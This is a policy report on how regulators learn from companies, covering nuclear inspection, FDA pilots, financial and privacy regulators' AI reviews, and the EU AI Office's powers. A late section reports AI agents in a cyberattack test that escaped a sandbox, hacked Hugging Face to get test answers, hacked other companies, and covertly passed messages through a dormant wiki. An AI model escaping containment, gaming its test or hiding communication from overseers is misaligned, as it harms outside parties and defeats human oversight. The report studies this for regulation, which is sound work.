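The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies less on what companies choose to report. It began stationing inspectors at some power plants in the late 1970s, and at every plant after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A resident inspector works at the plant full time, watches the control room, attends meetings and reads the plant's internal records of faults. The company must give the inspector an office and unrestricted access, and its staff may not warn each other that the inspector is coming.

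This is supervision as the first section defined it. A resident inspector learns how the plant normally runs, which makes odd behaviour easier to spot, but anything the inspector sees can lead to a violation notice. Staff therefore talk to the inspector without any promise of protection. However, the inspector also sees much that nobody would have volunteered.

Serious damage can still go unseen, as it did at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, the NRC asked Davis-Besse and plants of similar design about cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run for several more weeks before an inspection. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million over false statements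 to the NRC. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout, but they could not reach the lid while the reactor was running, so the NRC had depended on the company's account of it.

### Peer review with a regulator behind it

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear utilities also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to every US plant about every two years. The teams include engineers and operators borrowed from other companies. They watch people work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells chief executives at a private meeting how their plants compare.

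Joseph Rees examined this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at one plant could shut down all of them, which gave every company a reason to care how well the others were run. Rees found that peer pressure among executives was powerful, because none of them wanted to have the lowest grade at that meeting. He also argued that peer pressure wasn't enough without the NRC, which could fine a company or close its plant. A utility that ignored its peers knew it might have to deal with the regulator instead.

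His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but the company that owned it made too few changes. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's confidential reviews had identified the problem years earlier, but only a public sanction made the company act on them.

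This arrangement resembles the pyramid in responsive regulation, with an industry body doing most of the persuading. Like NASA's system, it separates the people who hear admissions of error from those who impose penalties. Unlike NASA, INPO hears from whole companies and can return to see whether they improved.

There is little evidence on candour. Reviewers from other plants probably hear more than an NRC inspector would, since they do the same jobs and can't issue fines, but INPO's confidentiality makes this hard to check from outside. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades, which suggests that plants were better run. But operator training, equipment and NRC oversight all changed too, so the trend can't show how much the reviews contributed. Rees's argument about sanctions has a similar weakness. Every US plant faced both INPO and the NRC, so he couldn't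 compare them with plants that had only peer review.

### Visits for learning at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the closest thing to a pure learning inspection in these industries. Through its Experiential Learning Program, staff who review medical devices visit manufacturers, laboratories and hospitals to see how people develop, make and use the products. The FDA states in its invitations that staff come to train, not to inspect or judge the site. Companies volunteer and can suggest what to show.

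A reviewer who has only read applications can learn a lot from these visits, such as why a test that looks simple on paper is hard to repeat in a factory. The visits are less suited to finding weaknesses, because the FDA requires sites to have a good compliance record. Its staff therefore mostly see companies that already comply well, and those companies choose what to show. In its invitations, the FDA also states the purpose of a visit without granting any immunity, much as the FTC did with its chatbot study. The programme is therefore better evidence that companies will explain their work to a regulator than that they will admit problems to it.

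The FDA tried a more ambitious approach with software. An app that helps diagnose an illness may change every few weeks, while the usual review of each product can take months. In 2017, the agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a pilot of "pre-certification". It planned to first assess how each company handled matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well would get a faster review of each product, or no review for some low-risk products, and would then share data on how the software performed in use.

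The FDA's final report on the pilot, published in September 2022, concluded that the agency would need new legislation to put this system into practice. Its existing powers are designed for judging individual devices, so it had to fit the pilot into an existing route for new types of low- and moderate-risk product. Few suitable products came through that route, and the FDA couldn't test the approach on a broad enough range of them.

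The pilot therefore didn't answer its central question, whether a good assessment of a company predicts safe products. The FDA would have needed comparable performance data on many products from companies with both good and bad assessments, and nine volunteers chosen from a much larger number of interested companies couldn't provide that. The agency did learn what its legal powers lacked before it committed itself to a permanent system, which was useful but took five years.

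### How well the comparison fits AI

An industry with few accidents can still learn from reports. Reynard's case for NASA's reporting system starts from the fact that accidents are rare, while near misses are common and the people involved can explain them. AI developers presumably have many near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or an agent that tried something its instructions prohibited.

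But investigators also learn from accidents which near misses matter. The earlier misunderstanding near Dulles looked far more important after Flight 514 hit the mountain. An AI reporting office would have fewer accidents to learn from, and would have to keep many reports whose significance it couldn't yet judge. Reynard's staff had some of the same trouble, and found that reports that looked trivial alone could reveal a real problem when read together.

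The exclusions would be harder to copy. NASA's system can exclude accidents because aviation has a definition of an accident and an agency to investigate it. When AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside computer systems, it was arguably an accident, a near miss and a possible crime at once. If the rules excluded such events, the office would miss some of the most informative cases. Including them would require the government to promise not to use reports of real harm, and the 1979 dispute suggests such a broad promise might not survive.

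Failures in AI are also less well defined. A pilot who knows the assigned altitude can see that the plane is 300 feet too high, but an engineer who notices that a model behaves differently in two versions of a test may not know whether anything is wrong. A scheme for disclosing violations, like the one Southwest used, would miss the engineer's observation. NASA's invitation to report "actual or potential" deficiencies fits much better, because the reporter doesn't have to decide whether a rule applies.

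The comparison with aviation is weakest on anonymity. If NASA deletes an airline's name from a report, dozens of airlines could still be the source. With five frontier developers, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and a description of an unusual training method could identify the company at once. An office could combine similar reports or delay publishing them, but that would protect a developer from the public more than from a knowledgeable regulator. Developers would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on a legal ban on using the reports against them.

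Individual engineers are harder to identify in a company with thousands of staff, unless only three people ran the test in question. A waiver of government penalties helps pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and probably worry more about their employer, so a waiver would do little for them, and protection against dismissal might do more.

Having few companies makes other arrangements easier. The United States has resident inspectors at 54 nuclear power plants, so posting a few officials at each frontier developer would be affordable. They would need access to test results and internal models, since being on site reveals little about software. Southwest's problem would be severe here, because a developer could offer a capable inspector a much better-paid job. Requiring inspectors to wait a long time before taking such a job, and having a second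 official review the developer's disclosures, would be inexpensive precautions.

Peer review is harder to transfer to AI. When INPO started, most US utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another plant wasn't working for a competitor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a reviewer from a rival would see valuable secrets. Shared fear could partly make up for this if developers believed one company's disaster would bring harsh rules for all. Even then, if Rees is right, the reviews would need the backing of a regulator that could stop a developer from using a model and had shown it was willing to.

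## Regulators that examined AI systems before writing rules

Since 2023, regulators in six countries have examined how companies build or use AI while still working out what to require of them. Most of the companies were banks, insurers and other businesses that use AI, often bought from someone else. Only the privacy regulators in South Korea and Italy dealt with frontier developers. Even so, the cases show what officials can learn this way and how much of it ends up in rules.

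### Singapore's review of banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, helped write principles for the responsible use of AI in 2018. These principles, such as fairness and transparency, left the details to banks. In mid-2024, MAS ran a thematic review of how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models, to gather good practices to share with the industry. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS supervises these banks and can inspect them, so a selected bank could hardly decline to take part.

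MAS looked at who oversees AI in a bank, how the bank tracks where it uses AI and ranks the risks, and how it builds, checks and monitors its models. Some of what it learned would be hard to find in an annual report. Deciding what counted as AI was difficult. Most banks started from the definitions in their existing policies for statistical models, and usually considered whether a model's output was uncertain. Most also kept a formal inventory of their AI, partly to stop staff from using models for unapproved purposes. Banks' use of generative AI, which produces text or images, was still at an early stage, and they used it to help staff rather than to deal with customers directly.

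MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025. In its announcement, reposted by Mondo Visione, MAS said the guidelines built on its 2024 review and on discussions with financial institutions. At least one of the review's findings clearly carried over. MAS had praised banks for ranking an AI system by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and the proposal called for assessments along the same three dimensions, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a law firm's summary.

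ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial companies in Asia, then responded that it supported the aim but considered the scope too broad. In March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS published a handbook developed with a consortium of 24 financial companies. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They still cover every financial institution and every form of AI, although Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that companies can tailor their approach to their risks.

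MAS had proposed a 12-month transition. The final version keeps that for the expectations on oversight and risk management, which start in October 2027, but gives companies until October 2028 to meet those on building and monitoring AI and on having enough skilled staff. The guidelines aren't law, so ignoring them isn't an offence, but MAS can take that into account when it judges how risky a company is.

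The last parts will therefore apply more than four years after the review. The technology has already changed since the review, when officials mostly saw generative AI that summarised documents or helped staff write code. The final guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human involvement. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance companies need for agents. The delay probably did less harm than it might have, because MAS had told other institutions to use the December 2024 paper as a reference while it worked on the guidelines.

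Banks can contribute to a review of good practices without being very candid. A bank loses nothing by describing its inventory of models, and a rule that requires inventories adds little work if it already has one. It has less reason to mention a control that failed. MAS therefore learned what careful banks do, which is useful for deciding what to expect of everyone else, but it probably learned less about whether those precautions work.

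### Australia's 624 uses of AI

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) looked for weaknesses as well as good practice. For its report *Beware the gap* (2024), it collected details of 624 uses of AI from 23 companies in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. All 624 were running or in development in December 2023 and affected consumers. ASIC can compel companies it licenses to provide information, though it describes what it sent as a request. If a company had many uses of AI, ASIC chose which ones to examine in detail, so the company couldn't show only its best work. ASIC also asked for internal documents and met 12 of the companies in June 2024.

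ASIC learned the most from internal documents. One lender used a model to predict which borrowers would default, and it could refuse credit to someone with a bad score. About 10 months after the lender started using the model, a senior committee received an internal report that described it as a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". According to the report, the lender had developed the model with "limited understanding" of another company's platform. The lender kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. It also told ASIC that it planned to use more AI because it would otherwise fall behind competitors.

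No customer or journalist could have read that report. But the lender wasn't quite being candid, because its staff wrote the criticism for their own managers and ASIC saw it because it had asked for documents. If the lender had never reviewed its model, ASIC would have received fewer documents and might have thought better of the lender. Pfaff and Sanchirico described this problem, in which a company that checks itself creates evidence against itself.

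ASIC also came close to measuring what companies leave out. It asked them to list the risks of each use of AI, and very few mentioned that a model might be biased against some groups of customers. When ASIC asked specifically about bias, more of them showed that they had considered it and taken precautions, and one said that it didn't test for it. Some of the omissions were reasonable, since bias matters less for some tools than for others. The others could mean that companies were withholding what they knew, or that they thought about bias only when a regulator raised it. ASIC did not test how the models affected consumers, so it had no independent check on the answers that described precautions.

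Another company noticed that its model was underestimating the risk of one group of customers and adjusted the model, which raised those customers' prices. The company kept using the results even though it acknowledged that some of them might qualify for a lower price. ASIC saw no evidence that the company had considered what this meant for its legal duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". ASIC could have started an investigation, but it published the finding as an anonymous case study, which it had not promised to do. In its press release, ASIC (2024) said it would take enforcement action over misconduct where appropriate.

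The totals are probably more useful for writing rules than any single case. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses already running but 22% of those in development, which gave officials a reason not to write rules only for the older kinds of model. Only 12 of the 23 companies had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and none seemed to have a specific way for consumers to challenge an AI system's output. Fourteen companies planned to use more AI, but only one of them appeared to have strengthened its controls first.

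ASIC could not find out everything, even from companies that cooperated. For 13% of the AI uses already running, companies did not specify the type of model. Some cited commercial sensitivity, and others had bought the model and didn't know. Outside suppliers had developed the models in 30% of all uses, and one company complained that suppliers were reluctant to share more than "standard marketing literature".

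ASIC gave companies a list of questions to ask themselves, such as whether they had an inventory of their AI and how they would check models from suppliers, but it wrote no new rule. It also used the findings to advise the Australian government, which was considering mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. The decision was the government's, and in December 2025 it published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead.

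### Live testing in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had largely decided against new rules specifically for AI before it began its live testing scheme. In January 2025, it told the prime minister that it would rely on existing rules, according to its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025). Unless the FCA changes its mind, the scheme can lead at most to guidance on what those rules require, or changes to how it applies them.

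Live testing is a form of regulatory sandbox. Companies apply with AI products that are past the prototype stage, and the FCA selects the participants. Each group then tests its products on real customers for about six months. Each company monitors the results and gives the FCA its test documents and other relevant data. In return, it can consult the FCA's technical and regulatory experts, and the FCA can give it individual guidance or waive or modify a requirement. The FCA describes the scheme as exploratory and says it isn't an audit or a certification.

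The FCA's questions are more practical than those in Singapore or Australia. For example, it wants to know how to judge whether a model is robust enough, and whether a company should use a model whose output nobody can explain. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) shows that companies were struggling with similar questions, such as whether 90% accuracy is good enough or it needs to be 95%, and whether it is enough for a model to match the people who did the job before. Some respondents also said that senior managers were reluctant to approve AI because they feared being held personally responsible. Officials are more likely to find answers in the results of live products than in a company's written policies.

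Of the 67 organisations and companies that responded, 15 were regulated financial companies. Respondents welcomed the idea but wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from its supervision. They presumably worried that what they said frankly to the testing team would reach their supervisors. The FCA recorded this request in its summary without replying to it. In its original proposal, the FCA stated that what it learned would support its "regulatory and supervisory approach", which suggests that at least general lessons will reach supervisors.

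*FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (Tuahene, 2026) lists the 14 participating companies, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander in the first group and Barclays, UBS and Experian in the second, which was announced in April 2026. The FCA promised a report on good and poor practice later in the year (FCA, 2026) and scheduled an evaluation of the scheme for the first quarter of 2027 (*FS25/5*, 2025). In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised UK financial regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

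### Three privacy regulators

Privacy regulators already had laws, but these predated the popularity of chatbots, so officials had to decide how the laws applied to companies that train models on personal data from the web or use AI to make decisions about people. The UK and South Korean authorities examined several companies and made recommendations, while the Italian authority began with an order against a single company.

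Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The companies consented to the audits under a section of the Data Protection Act that provides for voluntary audits. The ICO asked how the tools used candidates' personal data and whether they treated candidates fairly.

The ICO's November 2024 report described practices that a supplier would be unlikely to advertise. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name, sometimes to check for bias, although the ICO considered these inferences too inaccurate for that. Some companies had collected personal information from social media and job sites without the candidates' knowledge and kept it indefinitely.

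The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted fully or partly, and published questions for employers to ask before buying an AI recruitment tool. That is a good result for 15 months' work, but the companies may not have carried out all the recommendations they accepted. The findings don't seem to have led to a stricter law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the UK's limits on automated decisions. In the month the Act became law, the ICO published a strategy that made recruitment a priority and promised a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

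Since September 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has been able to carry out "preliminary inspections", which fall between learning inspections and enforcement inspections. It can start one when it sees a high risk to people's privacy, without waiting for a complaint or a leak. If it finds a problem, it recommends a correction, and the company has 10 days to say whether it accepts. An accepted recommendation counts as a corrective order. If the company refuses or doesn't follow through, the commission can start a full inspection. This resembles the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that the company knows the next step in advance.

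The commission used this power on OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two South Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn, and announced the results in March 2024. It found that they broadly met the basic legal requirements, but that developers weren't doing enough to remove resident registration numbers or credit card numbers that could be in the data they collected from the web. It also found that employees or contractors were reading some users' conversations to improve the models, and that the companies hadn't made this clear enough to users.

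The commission recommended that companies remove such numbers before training and tell users about human review. It also planned to send developers the addresses of web pages that exposed South Koreans' personal data so that developers could exclude those pages. Scholz thought this kind of help would encourage companies to share problems. The commission published guidance on using publicly available personal data to develop AI in July 2024 and broader guidance on generative AI in August 2025.

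A preliminary inspection can still be uncomfortable for a company. When the commission examined the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea for about two months. The commission found that the app had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had not disclosed this to South Korean users in its privacy policy.

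Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before it knew much about ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, shortly after a leak exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, and the Garante then set conditions for its return. The service was back by the end of April, after OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data in training, given people a way to object, and added an age check.

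No other regulator in this section got such visible changes so quickly. In December 2024, the Garante also announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. But a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. In the self-reporting model, a fine that courts may annul gives companies less reason to report their own violations.

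The Garante's order prompted Europe's privacy regulators to set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT. They issued a formal opinion on AI models and personal data in December 2024, about 20 months after the order. The Irish regulator had requested that opinion, so the Italian case was only part of the reason for it.

### Utah's mental health chatbots

Utah wrote into law a process for studying AI before legislating on it. A 2024 act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which studies selected topics and advises the state's legislature. The office can also make "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which temporarily reduce a company's legal exposure while it tests a product under agreed conditions.

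The office chose mental health as its first topic. It consulted people in the field and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellbeing chatbot for teenagers. The agreement gave ElizaChat time to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and more certainty about laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals. It also let the office see how a company planned to handle a teenager in crisis.

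The legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025, about eight months after the office opened. Companies must tell users that the chatbot isn't human, and may not sell users' health information or use what users type to target advertisements at them. The law also gives a company a legal defence if it has filed a written policy with the state on matters such as testing and user safety, and follows it. The defence gives companies a reason to keep informing officials after the study ends.

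Utah chose a permissive rule. Illinois banned AI therapy five months later but still lets therapists use AI for administrative work. It's hard to know whether working with a company showed Utah's officials that a ban was unnecessary or made them too sympathetic to the industry. A single company also can't have told them much about the general-purpose chatbots that many people confide in.

In January 2026, the office used the same power for a riskier product. It let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. If the office compares the doctors' decisions with the AI's, it will have a better basis for a rule than interviews could provide.

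### How quickly findings reached a rule

| Regulator | Could companies refuse? | Started | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, MAS | Not realistically | Mid-2024 | Published practices after about six months, final guidelines after more than two years |
| Australia, ASIC | Not easily | December 2023 | Report after 10 months, no new rule |
| UK, FCA | Yes | October 2025 | Report on good and poor practice planned for 2026 |
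| UK, ICO | Yes | August 2023 | Report after 15 months, no new rule |
| South Korea | No | Late 2023 | Recommendations within about five months, guidance by July 2024 |
| Italy | No | March 2023 | Immediate order, then a fine after 21 months that a court annulled |
| Utah | Yes | Mid-2024 | Law after about eight months |

The start dates aren't exactly comparable. For example, ASIC's is the date of its data, and Utah's is the date its office opened. But examining companies rarely took longer than a year. In Singapore, most of the delay came afterwards, from drafting, consultation and the transition period. A regulator that wants to act quickly would probably gain more by publishing interim guidance, as MAS did, than by shortening its inspections. Utah's speed is harder to copy because its legislature was already expecting the office's advice.

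It is much harder to tell whether the findings changed a rule, because nobody knows what the regulators would have written without them. The clearest link is MAS's three-part risk assessment, which appeared first in its review and then in its guidelines. But MAS had been working with banks on AI since 2018 and might have adopted something similar anyway. South Korea's commission announced plans for AI guidelines in August 2023, before its inspections, so the inspections could have affected what the guidelines said but not the decision to write them.

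A regulator could get better evidence with almost no extra work. Before an inspection, officials would write down the rule they would adopt if they had to choose that day. Afterwards, they would publish it with the final version and explain each change. If the two were nearly identical, the inspection would have confirmed what officials believed, but they would have learned little that mattered for the rule.

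### Who volunteers

Companies that agree to an examination may be the ones with the least to hide. Suppose 100 lenders use AI to decide who gets credit, and 20 of them know their system has a serious fault. If half of the other 80 volunteer for a review but only two of those 20 do, the regulator will see 40 sound systems and two faulty ones. It would estimate that just under 5% of lenders have a serious fault, when the true figure is 20%.

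The FCA's scheme selects for careful companies twice, because they have to volunteer and have to show that they tested their product effectively before applying. The testing requirement protects customers, but it also keeps out the companies whose testing is worst. The FCA says its criteria should produce a diverse and representative sample. Choosing large banks and small start-ups from different parts of the industry might make the sample representative in size and type of business, but it won't correct for how careful the companies are.

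Volunteers aren't always the most careful companies, though. Utah's programme appeals to companies unsure whether their product is legal, since they gain the most from a mitigation agreement. The recruitment companies that agreed to the ICO's audits had plenty to correct, perhaps because they didn't realise they were doing anything wrong. Finding a problem among volunteers is therefore more informative about the rest of the industry than finding none. Some companies that invited the ICO in were guessing candidates' ethnicity from their names, so others probably were too, but the ICO could not have concluded that the practice was rare if it had found no volunteers doing it.

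ASIC avoided self-selection by choosing the companies itself, but it acknowledged that its sample wasn't representative either. It had tried to pick heavy users of AI, but 11 of the 23 companies reported fewer than six uses, including two that reported none. The FCA could reduce its own self-selection problem by sending questions that arise in live testing to a random sample of companies that didn't apply. The answers would be less detailed, but they might show whether the volunteers are unusual.

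The other limitation is that most of these companies only use AI. The companies ASIC reviewed could not always identify the kind of model they had bought. Respondents to the FCA reported that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to provide details of their algorithms, known biases or margins of error, and that companies tended to rely on in-house models as a result. A regulator that inspects a bank to understand a frontier model may therefore learn mostly what the developer chose to tell its customers. South Korea's commission questioned developers directly, but about personal data rather than what the models might help someone do.

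## The EU AI Office's move from dialogue to compulsory requests

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, asks frontier developers what their models might help someone do. It has done so both before and after the Commission could enforce developers' duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Because the developers and their main duties stayed the same, one might compare what companies told officials before and after the change.

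### A year of dialogue

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as losing control of a model or a model helping with biological attacks. They must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model this advanced, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

During the first year, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges with developers about how they assess and reduce these risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the approach "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so this description reflects the companies' perspective.

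A developer could answer with little detail in these dialogues without risking a fine, but it had no promise that a frank answer wouldn't be used in a later case. The Act protects companies in its regulatory sandboxes from some fines, but the dialogues offered no similar protection. Everyone also knew that the dialogues would serve as inspections for learning only until a set date, when enforcement would begin.

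OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently. Landauro's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reports that, in May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. The same month, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the AI Office's director reminded members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. A company can offer access to a model without disclosing the problems its own engineers found. But access lets officials examine the model themselves, and in the dialogue phase they got it only from companies that chose to give it.

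### What officials can now demand

Four articles of the Act, which the Commission publishes online in their current form, set out the new powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers have to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. Since the stated purpose is to assess compliance, nearly every such request is an enforcement inspection. The partial exception is a request for information that the Act's scientific panel of independent experts needs for its own work.

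Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can bring in outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. As with the engineers' visits in Gujarat, officials can test for themselves. The detailed procedure came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

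Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Before using any of these three powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, during a dialogue under Article 93, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them. Such a settlement limits k, the cost of the tighter rules that a disclosure might bring, because the developer helps write its own remedy. But the developer has to discuss the risk first, and the Commission doesn't have to accept the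 offer. None of these articles stops officials from using what they hear in a structured dialogue as evidence for a fine.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and disobeying an order. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 doesn't include one.

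The difference affects a developer's incentive to answer truthfully. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for a serious breach. If the maximum fine for a misleading answer were €200 million, lying about the breach might look like the smaller risk. Under a single ceiling, the fine for lying can be as large as the fine for the breach.

Fines also require intent or negligence, so a developer that takes reasonable care and still gets something wrong shouldn't face one. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

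### Lighter scrutiny for signatories

Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code turns the Act's broad duties into more specific commitments. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that didn't sign. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust". Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to provide more detail. Under Article 101, the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

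This rewards a company for promising to behave well, which is easier than admitting that it hasn't. Toffel and Short's data on self-policing facilities are a reason for some caution, since only the facilities with clean records clearly deserved their lighter inspections.

In return, the Code requires signatories to report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

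### Models that broke out of tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

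On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems, also during cybersecurity tests.

Accounts conflict on how the EU learned of the incidents. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, as saying of the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But according to Foo (2026), senior Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public.

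Both statements can be true, because Benifei doesn't work for the AI Office and may have meant the Parliament. The officials are the better source on what the Commission received, although they had a reason to appear well informed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also states that OpenAI told the AI Office. The officials Foo quotes gave no dates, so "before" could mean weeks or hours. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so in OpenAI's case the officials presumably meant the company's role in it.

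Two more OpenAI incidents, both found by outside researchers, became public in September. In the first, OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

The second involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

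| Incident | How the public found out | What the AI Office received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Private notice before OpenAI's announcement, and an incident report |
| Three companies hacked by Claude models | Anthropic | Private notice before the announcement |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

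The Next Web wrote about the wiki incident on 7 September, saying that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. One of the outlets may be wrong, or they may be counting different documents as a report. Neither account shows that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident before the researchers went public.

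OpenAI was therefore most forthcoming about the incident it was least able to hide. Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack, so the self-reporting model's probability of discovery was already high. Anthropic's disclosure might be better evidence of candour if its victims hadn't noticed anything, but it came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and officials were looking for similar cases.

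### Whether the companies had to report

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

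If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, the argument based on Sol would not apply. A developer's duty to report could therefore depend on which models it happened to include in a test, even though officials would learn just as much from the escape either way.

It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be for the Code's deadlines to apply. The agents on the German wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline obviously applied. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly.

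American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" that has four categories. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to understand an incident quite well to know whether it must report it, when the purpose of reporting is to reach that understanding.

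In November 2025, the Commission published a template for incident reports and made clear that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should reassure companies a little, but officials may still act on the facts in a report, so it isn't a use restriction. A developer that files a borderline report, such as one about an escape from a test, also makes it harder to argue next time that the Act doesn't cover its tests. This is a form of k, and a company can avoid it by keeping its contacts with officials informal.

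### The first requests

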